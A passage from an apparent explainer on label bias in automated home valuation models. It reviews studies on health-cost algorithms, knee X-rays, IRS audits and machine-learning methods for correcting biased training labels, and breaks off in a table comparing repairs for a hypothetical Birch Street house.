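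A racial discount, however, lowers the prices of all the comparable homes, so it doesn't cancel out when a model averages them. Feedback alone wouldn't preserve the discount forever. If buyers stopped discriminating and half of the discount in the old estimates passed into each new round of prices, a 15 percent discount would shrink to 7.5 percent after one round and to less than 1 percent after four. If buyers keep discriminating, their offers renew the discount each round.

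Fu and colleagues didn't study the models lenders use. Estimates from those models could have a stronger effect than Zestimates, because a seller can ignore a website, but a lender's valuation may limit how much a buyer can borrow.

### Error against price and bias in price

| Study | Comparison | Evidence about bias in price |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Institute and Veros | AVM estimates and sale prices | None, if both include the same discount |
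| Almajed and colleagues | Predicted and official changes in value | None, because a steady discount cancels out |
| Smith and colleagues; Acevedo Villena and colleagues | Assessments or estimates and sale prices, across the price range | None about the cause of low prices |
| Avenancio-León and Howard | Tax burdens by race | Prices reflect neighborhood differences that assessments miss |
| Fu and colleagues | Zestimates and later prices | Estimates influence prices, but no test by race |

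The property tax gap comes closest to evidence of a racial discount, because if a discount lowered sale prices, assessments that ignore location would be too high. But flood risk or a long commute would have the same effect if the assessor's data omit them, so the size of the gap isn't enough to identify its cause.

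## Finding label bias with a second measure

Comparing a model's estimates with sale prices can't reveal a discount that both include. An auditor needs a second measure, which is a record of value that doesn't share the suspected bias of the prices used as labels. Homes have no obvious second measure, but researchers in medicine and taxation have had second measures of the quantities they study. Their studies show what a second measure can reveal and what properties it needs.

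### Health costs and illness

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that one widely used algorithm favored white patients. It had no data on race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most care.

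Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the scores with the label, cost, and found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who stopped there would have approved the algorithm, just as an auditor who finds equal sales ratios approves a valuation model.

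They then compared the scores with medical records. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but a long journey to the clinic, distrust of doctors or biased treatment could have reduced the care Black patients received. The cost records were accurate, like the deed to the Birch Street house. They were misleading only because the hospital used them to measure illness.

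Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top-scoring 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

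Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though that group then included fewer of the most expensive patients. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined illness and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. These figures are for a product from before 2020, and the manufacturer was already working with the researchers on a replacement.

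Medical records can be biased too, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. But if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than 4.8 to 3.8. A second measure can therefore be useful even if it shares some of the label's bias, as long as the analyst knows the direction of that bias.

### Knee pain and X-rays

Two members of the same team later worked on a 2021 study of knee arthritis. Radiologists grade arthritis severity from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had inferred that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain, but it could also have come from damage inside the knee that the grades didn't reflect.

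To find out, the researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, using the patients' own reports of how much pain they had as the label. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. If the extra pain came only from outside the knee, the X-rays should show no sign of it.

Black patients' average pain score was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients given the same grade by radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43 percent.

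A network could get this result by recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers found that the network's predictions still tracked pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race. They also trained a network only on X-rays of non-Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained more than twice as much of the gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large mixed samples explained nearly five times as much as the grades, so part of the improvement depended on including the group that the old grades had served badly.

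The choice of measure matters because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's predictions instead of the grades, the share of Black patients' knees that met thresholds for both pain and damage would rise from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers couldn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, or determine what the network had detected. A newer network might detect more in the same X-rays, so the knee could account for more than 43 percent of the gap.

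### Tax audits and random checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly audits returns it suspects, so its ordinary audit records have the same selection problem as records of police searches. But it also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that researchers can use this sample to estimate errors among all taxpayers, including those the IRS would never have suspected.

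In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used 71,878 of these random audits to investigate why the IRS audited so many Black taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They combined two methods, one that understates the racial gap and one that overstates it, and checked both against voter records from North Carolina. For 2014 returns, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal payment to low-income workers.

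According to public documents, the IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looked for credits people weren't entitled to, not for all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate what would happen under each target if the IRS audited the same share of claimants. The rates below come from the method that understates the gap.

| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
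|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who didn't meet the rules, an error that produces large overclaimed credits. The claimants who underreported the most tax were disproportionately not Black, and they had usually hidden business income, often so much that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit.

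The IRS's label, overclaimed credits, measured real errors but only part of what taxpayers owed. Underreported tax averaged $5,952 on returns chosen by predicted overclaimed credits, compared with $10,164 on returns chosen by predicted total underreported tax. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns from these claimants, but the extra tax found more than covers the difference.

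The target doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the IRS had wanted only to find overclaimed credits, perfect information would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.0. Prediction errors could account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS checks claims against birth certificates, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father.

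Random audits can also miss hidden income, and the comparison would be wrong if they missed more of it for one group. Elzayn and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the audits' known inaccuracies are mostly among people with high incomes.

The IRS has changed its audit practice since 2014, but it is not clear that it has changed its target. Its commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023, and the agency audited fewer claimants of the credit in the following fiscal year, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA). The report added that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the disparity. The agency then lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported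 that audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025. These losses make it harder to shift to expensive audits of business income. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that the agency was still concentrating on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

### The common procedure and its main assumption

These studies suggest a procedure that an auditor of valuation models could follow:

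1. Name the quantity of interest, such as illness instead of cost.
2. Find a second measure of it.
3. Take people or homes with the same model score, and check whether the second measure differs by group.
4. If it does, retrain the model on the second measure, or on a label that includes it.

For homes, the third step would be to compare houses in Black neighborhoods with houses in white neighborhoods on the second measure, using only houses that a model values at $255,000. If the houses in Black neighborhoods were higher on that measure, this would correspond to the extra chronic illness among Black patients.

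The procedure assumes that the second measure doesn't have the same bias as the label. Suppose that discrimination lowers a home's price by *d*, as before, and that the second measure is too low by a share *e*. Comparing the two gives

Apparent discount = 1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

If *d* is 15 percent and the second measure is correct, the apparent discount is also 15 percent. If the second measure is 5 percent too low, the apparent discount falls to 10.5 percent, and if it is 15 percent too low, the discount disappears. If the second measure is 5 percent too high, perhaps because it ignores flood risk, the apparent discount rises to 19 percent. An auditor therefore has to check whether discrimination has affected the second measure and whether that measure leaves out something buyers reasonably care about.

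### Rebuilding costs

Lumber and labor cost about the same on Ash Street and Birch Street, so the cost of rebuilding a house seems free of buyers' prejudice. Suppose either house would cost $240,000 to build today and has lost $40,000 in value to age and wear, so each building is worth $200,000. But a home's value also includes its land, which rebuilding costs don't measure.

Appraisers can estimate land value by subtracting the value of the building from the sale price. That gives $100,000 for the land on Ash Street and $55,000 on Birch Street, so a 15 percent gap in home prices becomes a 45 percent gap in land values. If the auditor adds the Birch Street land value back to the building, the total is $255,000 again, which still includes the discount. Using the Ash Street land value instead gives $300,000, but this assumes that the two plots are equally desirable, which is open to dispute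 if one of them floods.

Sales of vacant lots don't solve the problem. Anyone who avoids buying a house on Birch Street because of its residents' race would presumably avoid building one there too. Howell's proposal to value land by the communal resources it requires wouldn't use sale prices, but someone would have to price each resource. If that price were based on what buyers pay to live near a train station, discrimination could affect the valuation again.

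The deduction for wear isn't fully neutral either. If discrimination kept owners on Birch Street from borrowing for repairs, it is part of the reason their houses are in worse condition. The deduction is correct under the narrow definition of discrimination-free value, which is based on the house's current condition, but under the broad definition it removes part of the harm the auditor wants to measure.

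### Rents

Tenants don't need a mortgage and don't have to worry about resale, so some of the ways that discrimination lowers prices don't affect rents. Suppose the Ash Street house would rent for $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. Its $300,000 price is 12.5 times the yearly rent. If the Birch Street house would rent for $1,900 a month, the same multiple gives a value of $285,000, which is $30,000 above its sale price.

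If discrimination explains the whole $45,000 price gap, some tenants must also be avoiding the street, and an auditor comparing prices with rents would detect only two-thirds of the discount. But the same rents could occur without discrimination. A longer commute could lower rents by the equivalent of $15,000 in home value, and flood risk could account for the other $30,000, which affects only buyers because tenants don't pay to repair the building after a flood. An auditor who treated rent as a reliable second measure would then mistake the cost of flood risk for racial bias.

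The multiple is also hard to choose. Prices are lower relative to rent where landlords expect slow price growth, frequent vacancies or high repair bills. Those expectations can reflect real differences between streets, the landlords' own prejudice, or a correct forecast that later buyers will be prejudiced.

Discrimination can also raise rents. If landlords elsewhere turn Black tenants away, more of those tenants compete for homes on Birch Street, and rents there may rise above what they would be in an open market. The second measure would then be too high, and the auditor would overestimate the discount. Rents are most useful for a narrower question, such as whether trouble getting a mortgage lowers prices, and only where the auditor can compare streets with similar flooding, repairs and expected growth.

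### Changes in a neighborhood's racial makeup

Researchers can also follow a house as its neighborhood changes. Suppose a house sells for $200,000 when 10 percent of its neighbors are Black, and later for $216,000 when 60 percent are. If similar houses in other parts of the city rose by 20 percent over the same period, we would expect it to sell for $240,000, so its price is 10 percent below that. The house and its distance from downtown haven't changed, which removes two of the main problems with comparing different neighborhoods.

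But the neighborhood's residents may have changed because of its prices. If a large employer closes nearby, prices fall and poorer families, who are more likely to be Black, can afford to move in. The 10 percent would then come from the closure. Similarly, a neighborhood that becomes whiter often gets new shops and renovated houses at the same time, and these raise prices. The auditor would need a change in population that had nothing to do with local prices or investment.

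As in other repeat-sales comparisons, any discount already in the first price cancels out, so the auditor learns only how much the discount grew. The comparison works best for neighborhoods that began without a discount, which may differ from those where Black families have lived for generations.

### Experiments with buyers

In an experiment, researchers could show people the same house, with the same photographs, school scores and flood map, and ask how much they would pay for it. Only the described racial makeup of the neighborhood would change, at random. If offers varied with a standard deviation of 20 percent, about 250 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent difference.

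Random assignment means floods and commutes can't explain the result. But people might hide their prejudice, or be careless with money they aren't really spending. They might also assume that a Black neighborhood has problems the description doesn't mention, such as crime. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition, but the assumption would lower the price of a house even where it is false.

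Market prices are also hard to infer from individual offers. Suppose 30 people want to buy one of ten houses for sale around Birch Street. Fifteen would pay $300,000 whatever their neighbors' race, and the other 15 would pay only $240,000. The average offer is $270,000, which suggests a 10 percent discount. But there are enough unprejudiced buyers for all ten houses, so the houses could sell for $300,000, with no discount. If only five people would pay $300,000 and the other 25 would pay $240,000, the average offer falls to $250,000, which suggests a discount of about 17 percent. The owners now have to attract prejudiced buyers to sell all ten houses, so the common price could fall to $240,000, a 20 percent discount.

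Researchers would therefore need to recruit people actively looking for homes in a particular market and estimate how many of them compete for each house. Even then, the experiment would not measure discrimination by lenders or the lasting effects of past discrimination on local schools and streets.

### Natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign discrimination to neighborhoods, but a court ruling or a new policy sometimes changes it in one place but not another. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg used the 1948 ruling on racial covenants this way, and the research on redlining maps used boundaries and population cutoffs.

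Suppose a legal settlement makes a bank lend on equal terms around Birch Street, but not in a similar Black neighborhood across the city. If prices around Birch Street then rise 4 percent more than in the other neighborhood, this suggests restricted credit had been holding them down by about that much. The estimate covers only one cause of the discount, because buyers' prejudice affects both neighborhoods and cancels out in the comparison. It would be wrong if the settlement also paid for new parks.

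In the tax study, random audits gave Elzayn and colleagues a new label for each return, so they could retrain a model. Buyer experiments and natural experiments give only an average discount for a kind of neighborhood at a particular time. An auditor could compare that discount with the largest one under which a model would still count as fair, but couldn't use it to work out what an individual house is worth.

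### Searching for bias without a clean measure

Newer methods don't need a full second set of labels. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the health cost data and tested AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model learns each outcome for each group. It used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the data, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as the label. A small sample would also make an audit of homes cheaper. But the method can choose only between outcomes already recorded, so it would help with housing only if one of those outcomes were less biased than the sale price.

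Parikh and colleagues look for label bias using only the labels that may be biased. They train a model on part of the data, predict the labels for the rest, and flag cases where the model predicts a different label from the recorded one with high confidence. If the flagged errors are more common in one group, or mostly go in one direction, that suggests bias. They warn that their estimates may instead reflect the model's own errors.

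A model can flag biased labels when the bias affects only some of a group's labels and the model can learn a better pattern from the rest. If a discount affects every sale around Birch Street, there is no better pattern to learn, so the model would flag nothing. An auditor could keep the model from learning the discount by training it only on white neighborhoods. But the model would then also disagree with Birch Street prices for every other reason missing from its data. For example, if the white neighborhoods never flood, the model couldn't learn how buyers respond to flood risk.

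Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much of a label's bias a model will reproduce. In their simplest case, the bias in the labels adds this amount to the model's own:

Added bias = gap in label bias between the groups × how strongly the inputs reveal the group

They tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's program. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then created biased scores by raising men's and lowering women's by a chosen average amount. The model's inputs were numerical summaries of the application texts, with no explicit gender data. Changing names, pronouns and other clues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points. If the biased scores favored men by two points, the model would therefore reproduce about 1.8 points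 of that gap. At the largest gap tested, five points, the model's top 20 percent contained almost no women.

In a segregated city, location clearly reveals a neighborhood's racial makeup, so a valuation model with detailed location data should reproduce nearly all of a neighborhood discount. Isley and colleagues knew how much bias their labels contained because they had added it, but an auditor can't use the formula to find the size of the discount.

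They also found a gap without adding any bias. A model trained on the original scores rated the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version, possibly because the summaries left out relevant information related to gender. They warn that missing information and biased labels often cause problems that look the same.

A model with fewer inputs may reproduce less of the bias. According to Isley and colleagues, earlier research showed that removing some inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* applied this idea to the choice of inputs in the health cost case. For homes, the obvious input to remove is location, but this would also remove information about floods and commuting. The model's estimate for the Birch Street house would rise whether or not buyers discriminate.

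## Experiments in correcting biased labels

Removing an input such as location is one way to keep a model from learning a discount. Researchers have also tried giving some records more weight than others, requiring the model to treat groups alike, and specifying how the bias arose so that training can reverse it. They usually test these methods by adding a bias to the data and measuring how much of it each method removes.

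### Giving some records more weight

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed a correction that papers on label bias still take as a starting point. They assume that each person has an unobserved fair label, and that a decision-maker who tries to be accurate but is biased against one group has overwritten it. They also assume that the decision-maker changed the fair labels as little as possible for that amount of bias, and that the fair labels meet a fairness criterion the analyst chooses, such as equal approval rates.

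Suppose a bank's old records rate 60 of 100 white applicants as creditworthy but only 40 of 100 Black applicants, and an analyst believes that the fair figure is 60 for both. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the records with equal weights.
2. Compare its approval rates for the two groups.
3. If it approves too few Black applicants, give more weight to Black applicants whom the bank rated creditworthy and less to those it rated uncreditworthy.
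4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the approval rates match.

With no other information about the applicants, a favorable rating of a Black applicant ends up counting 2.25 times as much as an unfavorable one. The 40 favorable ratings then count as 90, which is 60 percent of the new total of 150. The labels stay the same, which Jiang and Nachum see as an advantage because a court might treat changed labels as falsified data.

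The assumption about small changes implies that bias cut every Black applicant's odds of a favorable label by the same factor, where the odds are the chance of a favorable label divided by the chance of an unfavorable one. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 to correct for this raises a recorded 20 percent chance to 36 percent and an 80 percent chance to 90 percent. If the bank had been unfair only to its weakest Black applicants, these corrections would all be wrong.

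Jiang and Nachum proved that with the right weights, a flexible model and enough data, training on the biased labels gives nearly the same result as training on the fair ones. But the method adjusts the weights until the model meets the criterion, so it treats the whole gap between the groups as bias. If only 40 of the 100 Black applicants really were creditworthy, the weight would still be 2.25.

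They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images to "2". They set its target share of twos to 10 percent, which is the true rate. A model trained on the altered labels without correction classified 88.2 percent of the test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 percent, close to the 97.9 percent achieved by a model trained on the true labels.

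The results on real records are harder to interpret. On the COMPAS data, reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in prediction rates between groups, but the error rate rose from 31 to 35 percent. An error here is a prediction that disagrees with recorded reoffending, and those records may be biased. The higher error rate could therefore mean that the model became less accurate or that it stopped copying a bias in the records.

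### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

A fairness requirement normally reduces a model's accuracy somewhat. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, it can instead make the model more accurate by offsetting a bias in the training data. Much of the later theory builds on their proof.

Suppose half the people in a large group A and half in a smaller group B are qualified for a loan. The best rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 10 percent of the time, so of every 100 people it accepts in group B, 90 are qualified. If biased raters mark half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified, the records for those 100 people will show 45 qualified and 55 unqualified. A model that minimizes its errors on these records will reject all 100.

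Blum and Stangl add a requirement called equal opportunity, under which the model must accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. The best rule still meets this requirement in the biased records. It accepts 90 of every 100 qualified people in group B, and since the raters' errors are random, it also accepts 45 of the 50 whom the records still call qualified. Rejecting everyone in group B would now require rejecting everyone in group A too, which would cause many more errors, so training selects the best rule instead.

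Let *r* be group B's share of the population, *e* the best rule's error rate, and *f* the share of qualified people in group B whom the raters mark down. When this is the only bias, the method recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*f*) − *e*] > 0

With *r* at 0.2, *e* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.5, the left side is 0.62. With *r* at 0.5, *e* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.9, it is −0.23, and the model makes the fewest apparent errors by rejecting everyone in both groups. If group B were only a fifth of the population in the second case, the left side would be 0.15 and the method would work, because group A would be large enough to outweigh the bad labels.

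The proof also holds only if the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both. The raters' errors must be unrelated to anything else about the person, and the data must be unlimited. If the raters marked down only the qualified people whom the best rule would have missed, the rule would seem to accept every qualified person in group B but only 90 percent in group A, so the requirement would exclude it.

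Similar repairs can fail even when these conditions hold:

- Equalized odds also requires the model to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group B are qualified and raters mark 10 of them down. A perfect rule accepts all 50, so it seems to accept 10 of the 60 people recorded as unqualified. In group A it accepts none, so equalized odds excludes the perfect rule.
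- Demographic parity fails when records are missing. If half of the qualified people in group B never enter the data, only a third of its remaining records are of qualified people. The best rule then accepts different shares of the two groups' records.
- Reweighting can fail when labels are wrong and records are missing. Suppose group B has 20 qualified and 60 unqualified people, but 40 of the unqualified are missing and raters mark down 10 of the qualified. Ten of the remaining 40 records say "qualified", which is the correct 25 percent, so reweighting changes nothing.

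*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the proof to any data distribution and any class of models. The proof still holds only if the most accurate model is fair and robust, so an analyst has to assume that the true outcomes don't conflict with the fairness requirement.

A discount on home prices breaks the condition that errors are random. Suppose a model predicts whether a home is worth at least $280,000. A 15 percent discount changes the label of every affected home that would be worth between $280,000 and about $329,000 without discrimination, and no others. Because these errors all fall near the cutoff, equal opportunity would not reliably recover the best rule.

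### Flipping labels on purpose

In a July 2025 study, Ceccon and colleagues measured how much damage biased labels do when developers don't try to correct them. They flipped 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group's favorable training labels. The table shows four of their eight comparisons. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each group's favorable cases that the model identified. The second column shows how well the inputs reveal a person's group, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly).

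| Outcome and groups | How well inputs reveal the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with 100% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |

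Label bias caused wide gaps between groups where the inputs revealed group membership. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing inputs one at a time, changing the labels had less effect on the gap.

Bias can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, the model also identified fewer favorable cases among white people as the number of changed labels grew. It couldn't separate the groups well enough to confine the bias to one of them, so it spread the errors over both. A valuation model that can't separate Birch Street from Ash Street would likewise spread one street's discount over both.

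Another experiment left the disadvantaged group out of training. With 20 percent of the labels changed, this gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

Parikh and colleagues tested ways to correct biased labels in a model that outlines faces. They shrank the training outlines for half of the women, and the model's outlines then overlapped the true ones 5.5 percentage points less for women than for men. Fairness constraints did not narrow the gap, which stayed at 5.6 to 5.8 points. Another method learned how each group's outlines were drawn and then drew every face in the style used for men, which cut the gap to 0.5 points. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, this method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

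The repair works only if the analyst knows which group has the better labels. For homes, this would mean valuing every house as if it stood in a white neighborhood, which would also ignore any real disadvantages other neighborhoods have, such as flooding.

The same experiment shows why a developer shouldn't choose a repair by its score on biased labels. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap measured against the biased outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

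### Stating how the bias arose

Baumann studies different kinds of bias separately, using simulated people whose true characteristics are known. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) adapted a simulator that Baumann had developed with others. Each simulated person has a resource, such as income, and related characteristics, such as education. Historical bias lowers a person's actual income, which then affects the outcome. Measurement bias lowers only the recorded income and does not change the outcome.

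This difference disappears when the bias is in the label. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that historical and measurement bias in a label are mathematically equivalent in this simulator. A model learns the same thing from a $255,000 price whether a clerk consistently recorded prices 15 percent too low or buyers paid 15 percent less, and the same calculation would correct either bias.

In their own repair, the developer writes the suspected bias as rules with probabilities. One rule might be that a loan officer rejects 30 percent of the applicants from a poor neighborhood who could repay. A neural network predicts whether each applicant could repay, and the rules convert that prediction into the chance that the bank approved the loan. Training adjusts the network until the converted predictions match the bank's records. The developer then discards the rules and uses the network's predictions.

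If the bias works in only one direction, the conversion is

Chance of recorded approval = chance of being able to repay × (1 − chance of biased rejection)

Suppose the bank approved 63 percent of a group of similar applicants. If it wrongly rejected 30 percent of those who could repay, 90 percent of the group could repay. If it wrongly rejected 10 percent, 70 percent could repay, and if it wrongly rejected nobody, 63 percent could. All three explanations match the records perfectly, so training can't determine which is correct. The researchers therefore don't have the program estimate the bias and the network together. The discount *d* can't be identified from home prices for the same reason.

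With the correct probabilities, the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained on unbiased data, for label, measurement and historical bias. It also worked when the groups really differed. Other repairs forced the groups' predictions to be equal, while this one removed only the difference that was due to bias under the rules. When the true chance of a biased label was 30 percent, the method was most accurate if the developer assumed 30 percent, and small errors in that figure reduced accuracy only slightly.

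The researchers also used data on 856 students. In an earlier study, annotators had received prompts that biased them against male students, then guessed from each student's background whether the student would pass an exam. The actual exam results served as the correct labels. The method predicted those results better than the competing repairs, but worse than a model trained on the results themselves. The competing repairs seemed to do better when judged against the annotators' guesses, so a developer without the exam results would have picked the wrong method.

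A developer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from a few correct labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 people from the affected group are enough to estimate the chance of a biased rejection to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, provided that all of them are known to deserve a favorable label. Getting within 5 points would take about 740. A bank could easily find that many people by lending to some applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays. But a developer of valuation models can't observe what any house would be worth without discrimination.

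### Choosing inputs that leave the bias behind

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, gives a rule for removing inputs when the label is biased. They recommend leaving out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction.

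Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose half of the 100 people in each of two neighborhoods commit offenses every year. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in the first neighborhood and 20 percent in the second. Consider the people with no arrest last year:

| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest last year | 70 | 90 |
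| Offenders among them | 20 (29%) | 40 (44%) |
| Arrests expected next year | 12 (17%) | 8 (9%) |

Using location improves the model's prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime. With location, the model would rate people in the heavily policed neighborhood as nearly twice as risky, even though they are less likely to be offenders. Without it, the model would give everyone in the table the same score of 12.5 percent.

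To apply this rule, an analyst has to know how the input relates to the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. The rule would favor dropping location from a valuation model if being on Birch Street lowered a house's price without lowering its discrimination-free value. If the street floods, location lowers both, and the rule would favor keeping it.

Isley and colleagues developed a practical way to choose inputs and tested it in May 2026 on the master's applications to which they had added a bias against women. With the program's admissions staff, they wrote 396 measures of things that ought to matter, of which 335 cover academic performance, 39 recommendation letters, 14 essays and 8 work history. They had a language model score every application on these measures, then trained a simple model on the scores, which they call rubric embeddings.

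The rubric model gave almost identical predictions for the male and female versions of an application, however much bias the researchers had added. The group of applicants it selected was also the most balanced and had the highest average original score. A model that used both the rubric and general summaries of the application texts predicted the biased scores more accurately but the original scores less accurately.

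Two simpler repairs did worse. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, but given a random man and woman, a model could still tell which was which 81 percent of the time. They also averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This reduced the number of women selected, because the text model had slightly favored women before anyone added a bias.

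The test favored the rubric. Admissions staff had helped write the rubric, and admissions officers at the same program had given the scores that counted as correct, so the rubric covered nearly everything those scores depended on. Isley and colleagues also acknowledge that biased labels can distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate measure. If women do more public service, a model trained on labels biased against women will undervalue public service.

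This would be a serious problem in valuing homes. A rubric might include floor area, condition, flood risk and travel time, but not the neighborhood. If the low-lying, distant homes are mostly in Black neighborhoods, a model would attribute the discount to flood risk and travel time. It would still value the Birch Street house at about $255,000, based on factors that look legitimate.

### Why a known bias is easier to remove

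In most of these experiments, the researchers used their knowledge of the bias to set up the correction. In the digit test, changing the labels raised the share of images labeled as twos from about 10 percent to about 28 percent, and Jiang and Nachum gave their method the original figure as its target. If they had believed 28 percent was correct and used that as the target, the method would have made no correction.

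The added biases were also simple. Isley and colleagues changed scores by an amount that depended only on gender, and Ceccon and colleagues changed labels at random within a group. A real discount could be larger for expensive houses, vary from street to street, or depend on who is selling. In a test on celebrity photographs, Adriaensen and colleagues found that labeling errors were related to three features of the images. Modeling all three worked much better than modeling one, but a developer has to suspect a relationship before writing a rule for it.

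The original labels are not necessarily fair. The income data come from the 1994 census, and discrimination could have lowered some of the women's incomes. A repair that restored those labels perfectly would have removed the bias added in the experiment but kept any bias already in them.

A developer could run a similar experiment with homes by cutting 15 percent off the sale prices in some white neighborhoods and checking whether a repair restores the original prices. A repair designed to reverse a 15 percent cut would pass, but it would also make the same correction in a neighborhood where prices are low because of floods. The experiment would confirm that the software works, but the developer would still need outside evidence of whether Birch Street has a discount and how large it is.

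### Three repairs for the Birch Street house

The Birch Street house sold for $255,000, 15 percent less than the $300,000 paid on Ash Street. Suppose a developer suspects that discrimination caused this gap, rather than floods and commuting.

The developer could drop location and any input that reveals it. If the streets have similar houses and equal numbers of sales, the model will value houses on both at the average price, $277,500. But the estimate depends on the mix of sales. If four in five sales were on Ash Street, it would be $291,000, even with the same discount.

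A second option is to raise estimates in Black neighborhoods until their average matches that of white neighborhoods. Suppose the Birch Street house is typical of Black neighborhoods, but houses in white neighborhoods are larger and sell for $330,000 on average. The developer would then value the Birch Street house at $330,000, or at $300,000 if they equalized values only among houses of the same size and age. Almajed and colleagues tried several such repairs on their San Antonio models and found that changing how a model trains generally reduced bias more than changing its data beforehand. But they had no discrimination-free values, so they couldn't test whether the repairs brought estimates closer to such values.

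The third repair adds back the suspected discount. For a discount of 15 percent, the developer divides $255,000 by 0.85 to get $300,000. This repair is the most transparent of the three because the developer has to state the discount, but it also makes the adjustment for a neighborhood's racial makeup explicit, which raises legal questions.

| Repair | Estimate | If discrimination explains the gap | If floods and commuting explain it |
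|---|---|---|---|
| None | $255,000 | 15% too low | Correct |
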